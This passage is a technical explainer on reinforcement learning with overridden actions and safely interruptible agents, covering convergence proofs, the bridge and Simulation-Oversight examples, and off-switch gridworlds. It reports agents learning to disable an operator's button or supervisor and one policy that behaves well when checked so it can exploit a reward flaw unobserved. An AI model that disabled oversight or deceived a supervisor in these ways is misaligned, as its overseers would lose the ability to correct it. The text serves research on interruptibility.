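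The theorem has three conditions. The rule $\Lambda_t$ must settle down to some fixed rule $\Lambda$. The step sizes for each state-action pair must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as happens with a step size of $1/N$ on the $N$th update of that pair. And some table $Q^\Lambda$ must satisfy the equation

$$Q^\Lambda(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\,\mathbb{E}_{A' \sim \Lambda(S',Q^\Lambda)}\,Q^\Lambda(S',A')$$

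The conclusion is that $Q^\Lambda$ is the only such table and that the estimates converge to it with probability 1.

The proof tracks the error, which is the difference between the current table and $Q^\Lambda$. Every target contains an old estimate multiplied by $\gamma$, so if the largest error in the table is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new targets are off by at most 9 on average, plus a small term that vanishes as $\Lambda_t$ settles. Each round of updates therefore reduces the errors, and the shrinking step sizes average out the noise in rewards and transitions.

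For Q-learning, $\Lambda$ is greedy and the equation for $Q^\Lambda$ is the Bellman optimality equation, which always has a solution. Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values of the underlying MDP if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its exploration also fades, so that its policy becomes greedy in the limit. The convergence guarantee for empirical Sarsa is weaker because it assumes that the algorithm's objective has a solution.

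### A case with no solution

It may not have one. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a single decision state, three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty.

Action 2 is never the best, so a solution would have to pick action 3 with some probability $p$ and action 1 otherwise. If $p$ is less than 1, the supervisor stays out and

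$$Q(3) = 1 + 0.9\,[(1-p) \times 2 + p\,Q(3)], \quad\text{which gives}\quad Q(3) = 2 + \frac{0.8}{1-0.9p}$$

This is always more than the 2 from action 1, so a greedy agent should pick action 3 every time, which contradicts $p < 1$. If $p = 1$, the supervisor executes action 2 at the next step and $Q(3) = 1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. Action 1 is then best, which contradicts $p = 1$, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

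As long as the agent explores even slightly, it never picks action 3 with certainty, so the supervisor never intervenes and the estimate for action 3 climbs towards 10. If the designer then switches exploration off, the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the supervisor executes action 2 instead, and the agent earns −2 in every episode. Because the agent records executed actions, it attributes each loss to action 2. Its estimate for action 3 stays near 10, so it keeps choosing action 3.

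### A case with two solutions

The theorem's claim that $Q^\Lambda$ is unique needs checking. Singh and colleagues, whose convergence result Langlois and Everitt generalise, derive existence and uniqueness from a property they call non-expansion. It requires that if two value tables differ by at most some amount in every entry, the next-state values they imply also differ by at most that amount. Taking the maximum has this property, as does averaging with fixed weights.

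An override can break it. Suppose two tables both give 6 for walking and 1 for turning back, but one gives 6.1 for running and the other 5.9. An agent with the first table runs, the bridge supervisor turns it back with probability 0.9, and the state is worth $0.1 \times 6.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.51$. An agent with the second table walks, and the state is worth 6. The tables differ by only 0.2 in one entry, but the state's values differ by 4.49.

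Langlois and Everitt avoid the issue in their proof by applying the same next-action probabilities to the current table and the final one. This step is valid for a greedy $\Lambda$, because the maximum is a non-expansion anyway. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore hold, but the proof for Empirical Sarsa has a gap.

A change to the bridge supervisor shows that the gap matters. Suppose the supervisor reads the agent's whole policy beforehand. If the policy takes the bridge at Start, the agent gets regular practice there and the supervisor lets it run. If the policy takes the bypass, the supervisor stops nine runs in ten, as before. Both "take the bridge and run" and "take the bypass" are then solutions of the empirical objective. Under the first policy, going to the bridge is worth 10 and the bypass only 4. Under the second, going to the bridge is worth 1.9, so the bypass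 is better. Empirical Sarsa can settle on either, depending on its early estimates and on chance.

Langlois and Everitt leave open under what conditions the empirical objective has a stable solution. The original bridge supervisor has exactly one, because every action at Bridge ends the episode. This fixes the values at Bridge, which in turn determine the value of "bridge" at Start.

### When the agent cannot try everything

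All three convergence results require the agent to keep executing every action in every state. In an ordinary MDP, a designer can ensure this by having the agent occasionally act at random. Langlois and Everitt warn that random exploration doesn't guarantee this when actions are modified, because it controls only which actions the agent chooses, not which are executed.

The simplest failure occurs when a supervisor always blocks an action. If the bridge supervisor stops every run, an agent that records executed actions never updates its estimate for "run", so whether it ends up preferring to run depends on that estimate's initial value.

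| Starting estimate for "run" | Learner | Policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | bridge, walk | 6 |
| 0 | Empirical Sarsa | bridge, walk | 6 |
| 20 | Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | bridge, run | 1 |
| 20 | Empirical Sarsa | bypass | 4 |

The agent that starts from 0 has learned nothing about running, although to an observer it would seem to have learned to respect the block. Any starting value below 6 would have produced the same behaviour.

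When estimates start at 20, Q-learning passes the untested estimate for running back to Start, where "bridge" also comes to look worth 20. The agent then gets a return of 1 in every episode, the lowest possible in the task. Designers sometimes set all starting estimates high on purpose so that the agent tries every action at least once. This method lowers an estimate that is too high only after the agent tries the action, so the estimate for a blocked action stays high. Empirical Sarsa does better from the same starting values because it values the bridge by what the supervisor executes there, although its estimate for running stays at 20.

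Recording the chosen action removes this problem. The agent then records a reward of 1 for "run" each time, so its estimate falls to 1 whatever its initial value.

### Simulation-Oversight

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions on Simulation-Oversight, the task in which a supervisor forces the agent to abort in Real if its policy exploits the flaw in Sim.

The experiment compared four algorithms: Q-learning on executed actions, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa, and UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tests whole policies and repeats the tests when the scores are noisy. Each algorithm had 100 independent training runs of 10 million steps. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy, which gave more than 99% probability to a single action in each state. Langlois's *MAMDP Experiments* provides the code and commands for rerunning the experiment.

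The stated rewards determine the expected return of each learned policy. No algorithm ended with the honest policy, which in the table means the one the supervisor would like to see.

| Learner | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
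| Evolution strategy | Real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | complete | complete | 1.8 |

10% of the time, the agent lands in the place it did not pick. Q-learning picks Real and earns $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$ on average, although its Q-table gives a value of $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor forcing an abort in Real, so it picks Sim and earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$. It would do better to complete the task in both places, but its updates never connect the abort in Real with its behaviour in Sim.

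The training curves show that the three value-based learners all began with the honest policy, with returns close to 2, because their estimates started out tied and the tie-breaking order happened to favour it. With further training, each switched to a policy that earned less. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data than the others to find its own policy.

Langlois and Everitt compare the evolution strategy's policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under observation to gain the freedom to misbehave. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best agents here, even though these earn the least, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw make it obvious to the supervisor that the reward is wrong. This argument depends on the supervisor responding by repairing the reward. If the supervisor instead stopped checking and left the reward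 unrepaired, both agents would exploit the flaw in every episode.

The results in this environment also depend on exploration. The three value-based agents kept acting at random 10% of the time, so the simulated agent exploited the flaw in about 93% of checks and the real one got past the supervisor in the other 7%. In those cases, Q-learning could observe the reward of 3 for exploiting in Real.

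The convergence theorem for Virtual Sarsa requires exploration to fade, but a schedule that works in an ordinary MDP can fail when actions are modified. Singh and colleagues prove that taking a random action with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state gives coverage in an ordinary MDP. In Simulation-Oversight, an agent that prefers to exploit in both the supervisor's simulation and Real executes "complete" in Real only if it explores in both. The probability of this falls as $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum, so "complete" reaches the environment only finitely many times. One try is enough if rewards are fixed, but if they are noisy, the estimate could freeze at a wrong value.

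### Why recording choices does not always help

Q-learning on chosen actions earned as much as reward maximisation on the bridge, but could not do so in Simulation-Oversight. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which the outcome of an action depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action. "Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor fills a box with money according to what it expects the player to choose. The paper shows that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy.

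The evolution strategy's policy in Simulation-Oversight fails this test because it completes the task in Sim for a reward of 0, when exploiting there would give 1. The honest policy fails for the same reason. A learner that compares action values in Sim will always find that exploiting has the higher value there, whatever happens in Real. Once it exploits in Sim, every choice in Real leads to an abort and a reward of −3, so its best option is to pick Sim. A Q-learner that records chosen actions can therefore converge only to a policy with a return of 0.6, the same as Empirical Sarsa's.

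*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly in such environments, since action values describe a world that does not react to the policy. A designer may not want this, because in Simulation-Oversight, evaluating whole policies produces the agent that deceives its supervisor.

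### The inverting bandit

A second experiment removes any effect of actions on later states by using the one-state task in which $P_A$ favours the actions the policy is unlikely to pick. Researchers call a one-state task a bandit and its actions arms. The three arms here give rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

There are no later steps for Empirical Sarsa to take into account, so the theory predicts that it will behave like Q-learning. It did, and both algorithms, like Virtual Sarsa, chose the first arm every time. The environment mostly received the other two arms instead, and the average reward was −0.46.

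The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst arm. Its final policies gave the three arms average probabilities of 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65 and earned 0.55. They came close to the best possible policy, which never picks the first arm, picks the third about twice as often as the second, and earns about 0.58.

Langlois and Everitt also ran REINFORCE here, a policy-gradient algorithm, which means it adjusts the policy directly. It chose the arms with average probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0, for an expected reward of −0.54. This is worse than Q-learning and close to −0.58, the lowest expected reward any policy can get. They state that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms they analyse, but leave the precise description to future work.

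The raw result is slightly ambiguous because the probabilities are averages over runs. Each run may have ended with a policy that chose between the first two arms with equal probability, or half the runs may have settled on one arm and half on the other. The equal-probability policy earns −0.54, whereas an even split between runs would average about −0.24. The figures are therefore evidence that each run ended with the equal-probability policy, unless Langlois and Everitt computed the reward from the averaged policy. The four objectives do not explain the result in either case.

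### Does "on-policy" predict the response?

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave an earlier, simpler account, in which off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning ignore changes to the agent's behaviour, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt reject the off-policy/on-policy distinction as a predictor of how an algorithm responds, and give Virtual Sarsa as a counterexample.

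How much this counterexample proves depends on how "off-policy" is defined. Langlois and Everitt count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it samples the next action from the agent's current policy. Singh and colleagues call an algorithm off-policy if it may update on hypothetical actions, meaning actions other than those executed. Virtual Sarsa does this whenever the supervisor overrides the action it sampled. Under this definition it is off-policy, and the older account still holds, because Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do not respond to the supervisor, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies do.

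Langlois and Everitt are still right that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how it responds to modified actions, and the better evidence for this does not depend on how one labels Virtual Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, yet one takes the bypass and the other walks across the bridge. In Simulation-Oversight, one avoids the supervisor and the other deceives it. REINFORCE is also on-policy, and in the bandit it matched neither. Q-learning is off-policy by any definition, but it runs on the bridge if it records executed actions and walks if it records chosen ones.

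Small changes to an update can have the same effect. Many deep learning systems use multi-step returns, which credit an action with the next few rewards the agent actually received, plus an estimate for the rest. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step returns in Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, because these returns introduce partly on-policy behaviour. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid a hazard that makes the agent's later actions random. They expected an off-policy learner to overlook this hazard. In the bridge example, a Q-learner with two-step returns would credit "bridge" with the reward it actually received after choosing to run, about 1.9 on average, and would take the bypass.

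## Learners that neither avoid nor seek interruption

Q-learning on executed actions ignores the supervisor, so on the bridge it earns 1.9, while other learners earn 4 or 6. This becomes an advantage when the agent can remove the supervisor, because it has no incentive to do so.

Suppose the agent has one more action at Start, "switch off", which gives a reward of −1 and leads to the bridge with no supervisor. Running there always gives a reward of 10, so switching off and then running gives 9 in total. The unsupervised bridge is a separate state, so the agent can tell which bridge it is on.

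| Learner | "Bridge" | "Switch off" | Choice at Start | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | 10 | 9 | bridge | 1.9 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | bridge | 1.9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.9 | 9 | switch off | 9 |
| Q-learning, chosen actions | 6 | 9 | switch off | 9 |
| Reward maximisation | no estimate | no estimate | switch off | 9 |

Q-learning on executed actions already assigns the supervised bridge a value of 10, so switching off the override would lose 1 in reward and gain nothing. Every learner that counts the override gives up reward to remove it. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes the same behaviour in a small grid world, where an agent earns reward by staying in one cell and an operator's button moves it away. If the operator uses the button during training, the agent learns to walk to the button, disable it and come back. Its total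 reward is 9,945, slightly below the maximum.

A learner can also fail by seeking interruption. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent that expects a negative return from continuing does better by getting itself shut down. A designer who wants an operator to stay in control therefore needs a learner that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

### The interruption scheme

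*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, for a reward of 0. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

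Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to have the interruption temporarily take over the agent's behaviour, as though the agent had decided to act differently. If the operator's intervention were instead an event in the world, the agent would learn about it as it learns about other parts of its environment, such as walls. The scheme combines a trigger $I$, a substitute policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ and a probability $\theta_t$, which can change over time.

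The designer sets $\theta_t$, which is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it.

The trigger does not depend on the action the agent has just chosen, so the scheme does not cover a supervisor who stops the agent only when it chooses to run. That case requires Langlois and Everitt's extension to arbitrary modifications.

### The definition

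Suppose an agent has been learning under interruptions for $t$ steps, and from that moment no interruption ever happens again. Let $V^{\pi}_t$ be the return the agent's own policy $\pi$ would then collect, and $V^{*}_t$ the most that any policy could collect from the same point. Orseau and Armstrong call $\pi$ safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every substitute policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

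$$V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0$$

with probability 1. A weaker version asks only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which leaves room for occasional lapses.

The definition compares the learner with the best possible policy from the learner's current situation. If the learner has already wrecked a bridge, the best possible policy also has to start with the bridge wrecked. Orseau and Armstrong chose this starting point because a general environment can allow irreversible mistakes.

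The best policy for the uninterrupted task meets the definition trivially, but the policy that collects the most reward under interruptions may not. A two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$ shows why. In the first state, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, $a$ gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0.

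Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, it is worth no more than

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

Staying in the first state and taking $b$ forever is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. The agent that maximises its actual return therefore avoids going where the operator can interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, it would remain in the first state, and its return would stay 0.2 below that of the best policy.

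Orseau and Armstrong assume throughout that the reward function is correct, but the bridge's reward function is not. Under the definition, the agent should not learn from interruptions, so a designer who wants overrides to teach it caution needs another method.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

If the trigger fires whenever the agent reaches a certain state and the agent always obeys, it only ever executes the substitute action there and learns nothing about the others. So the probability of obeying, $\theta$, has to stay below 1 while the agent learns. It also has to approach 1, because an emergency button must work reliably.

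Exploration has to fade as well, or the agent would never become greedy. In the worst case, an action reaches the environment only when the agent explores and ignores the button in the same step. On the $n$th visit to a state, the probability of this is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon_n\,(1-\theta_n)}{|\mathcal A|}$$

Orseau and Armstrong set $\varepsilon_n = c/\sqrt n$ and $\theta_n = 1 - c'/\sqrt n$, with constants $c$ and $c'$ between 0 and 1. The product $\varepsilon_n(1-\theta_n)$ then falls as $1/n$. Because the sum of $1/n$ grows without limit, the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma guarantees that the agent executes the action infinitely often. With the more usual $\varepsilon_n = c/n$, the sum would be finite and the agent could stop trying the action for good, the same trap that Simulation-Oversight contains.

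If $c' = 1$, the agent ignores the button 10% of the time on its 100th visit to a state and 1% of the time on its 10,000th. Orseau and Armstrong also offer a schedule based on total time, with $\varepsilon_t = c/\log t$ and $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, under which the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. Shrinking $c'$ to 0.001 cuts this to about 7 in 100,000, and the guarantee still holds, but the agent then gathers the data it needs from interrupted states roughly a thousand times more slowly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$ could rise faster without losing convergence.

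### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

The proof for Q-learning assumes finitely many states, a route from every state to every other, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at the usual rate. If the interrupted agent keeps executing every action in every state, its estimates still converge to the optimal values of the uninterrupted task. As exploration fades, the agent's own policy becomes greedy with respect to those values, so it is optimal once the interruptions stop, as the definition requires.

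Ordinary Sarsa fails. It uses the executed next action, so in the limit it values a next state $s'$ at

$$\theta I(s')\,\mathbb E_{a' \sim \pi^{\text{INT}}} Q(s',a') + [1-\theta I(s')]\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The weights in this mixture don't depend on the agent's estimates, so the cases of no solution or two solutions, which can occur with Empirical Sarsa, can't occur here. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa converges, and the policy it converges to is the best one under interruptions. In the two-state example, that policy stays in the first state forever.

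Safe Sarsa changes one term in Sarsa's update, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy. Virtual Sarsa uses the same update. The interruption no longer appears in it, so the rest of the proof follows the one for Q-learning.

Safe Sarsa can also be read as ordinary Sarsa plus a compensatory reward, as *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) presents it. When the supervisor turns a runner back, ordinary Sarsa credits "bridge" at Start with the 1 for turning back. Adding a corrective reward of 9 to the update, which Q-learning does not need, raises this to 10, the value the agent would have used if nobody had stopped it.

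Riedl and Harrison propose a different remedy, a modified button that switches the agent to simulated observations. While the operator moves the agent's body elsewhere, the simulation shows the agent still in its rewarding cell. The agent learns to stay in that cell and leaves the button alone. The designer does not have to change the update rule, but needs a simulation good enough for the agent to learn from.

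Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms are as easy to repair. They suggest that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may be harder.

### An agent too powerful to build

Some writers on AI risk, such as Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, have argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample based on a design that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published in 2011.

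The agent searches a numbered list of all computable deterministic environments for the first one that matches everything it has observed, then follows the best policy for that environment. No computer could run this procedure, so the agent is a mathematical ideal. From time to time it also acts at random for $\log t$ steps in a row, in case its current model is wrong. In the original design, such a burst starts at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. Orseau and Armstrong raise this to about $1/(2\sqrt t)$, which lets them use $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With the original rate, $\theta_t$ would have had to rise as slowly as $1 - 1/\log\log t$.

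They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every computable deterministic environment. The true environment is on the list, and no observation can contradict it. The agent only moves down the list and never past the true environment, so it settles on one model after a finite time. It spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, so it almost always follows the best policy for that model.

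The model the agent settles on may still be wrong, but its policy cannot fall short of the true optimum by more than any fixed amount infinitely often. If it did, the two policies would lead to different futures, and following one of them for a fixed number of steps would produce an observation that contradicts the model. Uninterrupted exploratory bursts of at least that length happen infinitely often, and in infinitely many of them the random actions match that policy by chance. The agent would therefore have discarded the model rather than settled on it.

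The result shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent resist interruption. This agent is indifferent because it picks the best policy for a model in which it always carries out its own choices. An equally powerful planner whose model included its own interruptions would instead behave like the agent that stays in the first state.

### Several learners at once

A second learner in the same environment can break the guarantee. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him.

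Bob's car learns to tailgate Adam's because a faster trip outweighs the small penalty. When it snows, Adam wants to slow down, and his brake works, but he can't use it safely with Bob's car so close behind. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not help, because nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, and it treats Adam's braking as ordinary traffic.

The earlier definition compares a policy with the best one, but here the best policy for one car depends on what the other has learned, and learning among several agents may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by what happens at each step. First, there must be a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which the agents still try every action in every state. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update must not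 depend on $\theta$.

Agents that observe the actions every agent executes and keep a value for each combination meet this definition if they use Q-learning or Safe Sarsa. The reward and the next state depend only on the combination executed, whether or not an operator forced part of it.

Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, so interrupting one agent can change what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. If the second agent currently prefers 1 and its operator also forces 1, the first agent earns a reward for picking 0 only when the second picks 0, which happens with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% at $\theta = 0.9$. The first agent's estimate for 0 therefore depends on how often the operator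 interrupts the second.

The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. In the matching game this restores the 10%, but it also discards a lot of data. If each of ten agents is independently interrupted 10% of the time, they keep only 35% of their steps. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, thought the mechanism seemed too strong and asked what would change if the agents could share a model of the interruptions.

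Discarding data can also introduce its own bias. *Safely Interruptible Agents* warns of this, and *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where deleting every interrupted episode misleads the learner. In the river example, suppose Start also has a ferry, which meets calm water half the time for a reward of 8 and a storm the other half for −10, and the supervisor interrupts every stormy trip. An agent that deletes those trips values the ferry at 8, although trips would average −1 without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias by deleting single steps instead of whole episodes. In their model, a step's outcome does not affect whether that step is interrupted, so the step that leads into the storm stays in the data.

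Exploration becomes harder with more agents, because in the worst case all $m$ agents have to explore and ignore their buttons in the same step. This happens with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m$. El Mhamdi and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ each fall as one over the $m$th root of $n$, but the product is then $1/n^2$, whose sum is finite. This looks like a slip, since their proof needs $1/n$, which the $2m$th root gives. Their alternative schedule, based on $\log t$, is unaffected. With the $2m$th root, each of two agents would ignore its button 10% of the time on the 10,000th visit, compared with 1% for a single agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that operators rarely interrupt every agent at every step, so schedules that fall faster may be enough in practice.

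Even when both conditions hold, interruptions can change the outcome because they push the agents towards some states more than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that where learning could settle in several places, this may make it more likely to settle in one of them.

### Before the limit

Orseau and Armstrong's definition describes a learner after unlimited time. Q-learning on executed actions eventually stops using the switch, but this can take a long time.

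Suppose the agent has already run across the unsupervised bridge and knows that "switch off" is worth 9, but no run has yet got past the supervisor. Its estimate for running under supervision is still 0, so the supervised bridge looks worth the 6 for walking. The agent switches the supervisor off in nearly every episode. To correct the mistake it has to pick "bridge" by exploration, pick "run" by exploration, and get past the supervisor. If it acts at random 10% of the time and has three actions to choose from in each place, that takes 9,000 episodes on average:

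$$\frac{0.1}{3} \times \frac{0.1}{3} \times 0.1 \approx \frac{1}{9000}$$

The supervisor makes good data about the supervised bridge scarce, and that favours the place where there is no supervisor.

Practical training settings can also keep a learner from converging. When Langlois and Everitt trained Virtual Sarsa on a gridworld with an off switch, individual runs fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. They attribute this to a fixed step size, which violates the convergence theorem's conditions.

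A designer can easily avoid the problem if the agent can be trained without interruptions and then stops learning. An operator can then interrupt it at will, and it will learn nothing from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong point this out, and the problem they address arises with agents that keep learning while in use.

### When the agent cannot keep a table

All the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Larger systems use function approximation, usually a neural network, so one update changes the estimates for many states at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

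Forgetting is another risk. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that a deep Q-network can forget experiences that its current policy has made rare, and may then repeat old mistakes. They study catastrophes rather than interruption, but an effective supervisor also makes some experiences rare. A network may lose the value it learned from a successful run before the next one occurs, whereas a table would keep it.

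An experiment by Möhn bears only loosely on the question. He trained Q-learning and a version of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, estimating values with a linear formula over features of the state instead of a table. In one condition, an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right of centre. To keep the comparison fair, he left out the steps in the uninterrupted runs that came after such a crossing.

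| Learner | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both learners ended up further to the left when interruptions came from the right, and Q-learning, which is supposed to be indifferent to interruption, moved more. The shifts are small, less than a fifth of the spread in the cart's position, and Möhn says the experiment left him with more questions than answers. It also doesn't test the theorem, because his interruptions end the episode. The learner loses the reward it would have collected afterwards, and even a perfectly accurate Q-table would reflect that loss. A test of the theorem would have to switch the agent to a substitute policy and let the episode continue, which Möhn lists among his ideas for further work.

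### No reason to keep the switch

An agent that is indifferent to the switch has no motive to protect it. On the bridge, Q-learning leaves the supervisor on only because the "switch off" action carries a penalty of 1. If the switch lay on a shortcut and using it gained the agent 0.5, the plan would be worth 10.5 and the agent would take it, even though it has no interest in escaping supervision. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* acknowledges a similar weakness in corrective rewards. An agent that deleted the correction from its own program would neither gain nor lose by it.

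The same paper suggests a small extra reward that would make the agent prefer to keep the correction. The bridge example shows why a small amount may be enough. Q-learning on executed actions gains nothing from the supervisor's absence, so any penalty for switching off the supervisor deters it. Q-learning on chosen actions is deterred only if the penalty exceeds 4, and Empirical Sarsa only if it exceeds 6. An indifferent learner may still switch off the supervisor, but a small penalty can prevent this if the designer can recognise and penalise every way of doing so.

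Defenders of indifference also claim less for it than critics sometimes suppose. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats it as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes. The 2017 paper on indifference likewise presents agents that actively help people guide them as a hope for later work. It argues that indifference is useful in the meantime because the methods are simple changes to the reward, work even if nobody fully understands that reward, and should keep working however capable the agent becomes.

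Indifference to interruption is not always enough. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that an operator stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. A safely interruptible robot acts as though it will never be interrupted, so it will start an all-night job even at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong expect that getting a robot to prepare for interruptions will need a completely different solution.

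## Self-damage and other changes a learner should anticipate

Q-learning on executed actions leaves an off switch alone because it ignores every modification of its actions, including those caused by damage the agent does to itself. The designer, however, wants the agent to anticipate and avoid such damage.

### An injury at the bridge

Suppose nobody supervises the bridge, and the agent has one more action at Start, "jump". Jumping gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the bridge, but injures it. From then on, any action it chooses becomes "turn back" nine times in ten. Being at the bridge injured is a separate state from being there uninjured, so the agent can tell whether it is hurt.

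A healthy agent that runs gets 10. An injured agent gets an average of 1.9 if it tries to run and $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$ if it tries to walk. Jumping and then trying to run yields an average total of 2.9.

| Learner | "Bridge" | "Jump" | Choice at Start | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | 10 | 11 | jump | 2.9 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 11 | jump | 2.9 |
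| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 2.9 | bridge | 10 |
| Q-learning, chosen actions | 10 | 2.9 | bridge | 10 |
| Reward maximisation | no estimate | no estimate | bridge | 10 |

Q-learning on executed actions assigns running a value of 10 whether or not the agent is injured, so jumping appears to add a reward of 1 with no downside. The agent jumps in every episode and earns less than the 4 it could have earned by taking the bypass.

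Empirical Sarsa's blind spot for the current step does no harm here, because the injury affects every choice in the same way.

Q-learning on executed actions would learn to jump for any positive reward, whereas the learners that account for the injury would jump only for a reward above 8.1.

### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues include one test of each kind. In both, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and episodes last at most 100 steps.

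In Off-Switch, the agent walks through a warehouse corridor. In one cell, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid. An agent that avoids the button gets 42 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −29. An agent that presses the button always gets 38. The designer wants the agent to leave the button alone, so the safety score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which avoiding the button earns more than pressing it.

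In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives a reward of 5, but the agent then acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. The designer wants the agent to walk around the flask. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, 20 times each for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, but Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded. During an interruption, the agent may choose "left" while the environment executes "up", and the researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up".

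In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues did not test A2C on this grid, because whisky raises the rate of random exploration and A2C has no setting for that rate. They also reported no Off-Switch result for the Sarsa version. Their results therefore show that Rainbow passed Off-Switch and failed Whisky-Gold, but they don't include a learner that did the reverse.

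Langlois and Everitt filled this gap by running four algorithms on both grids.

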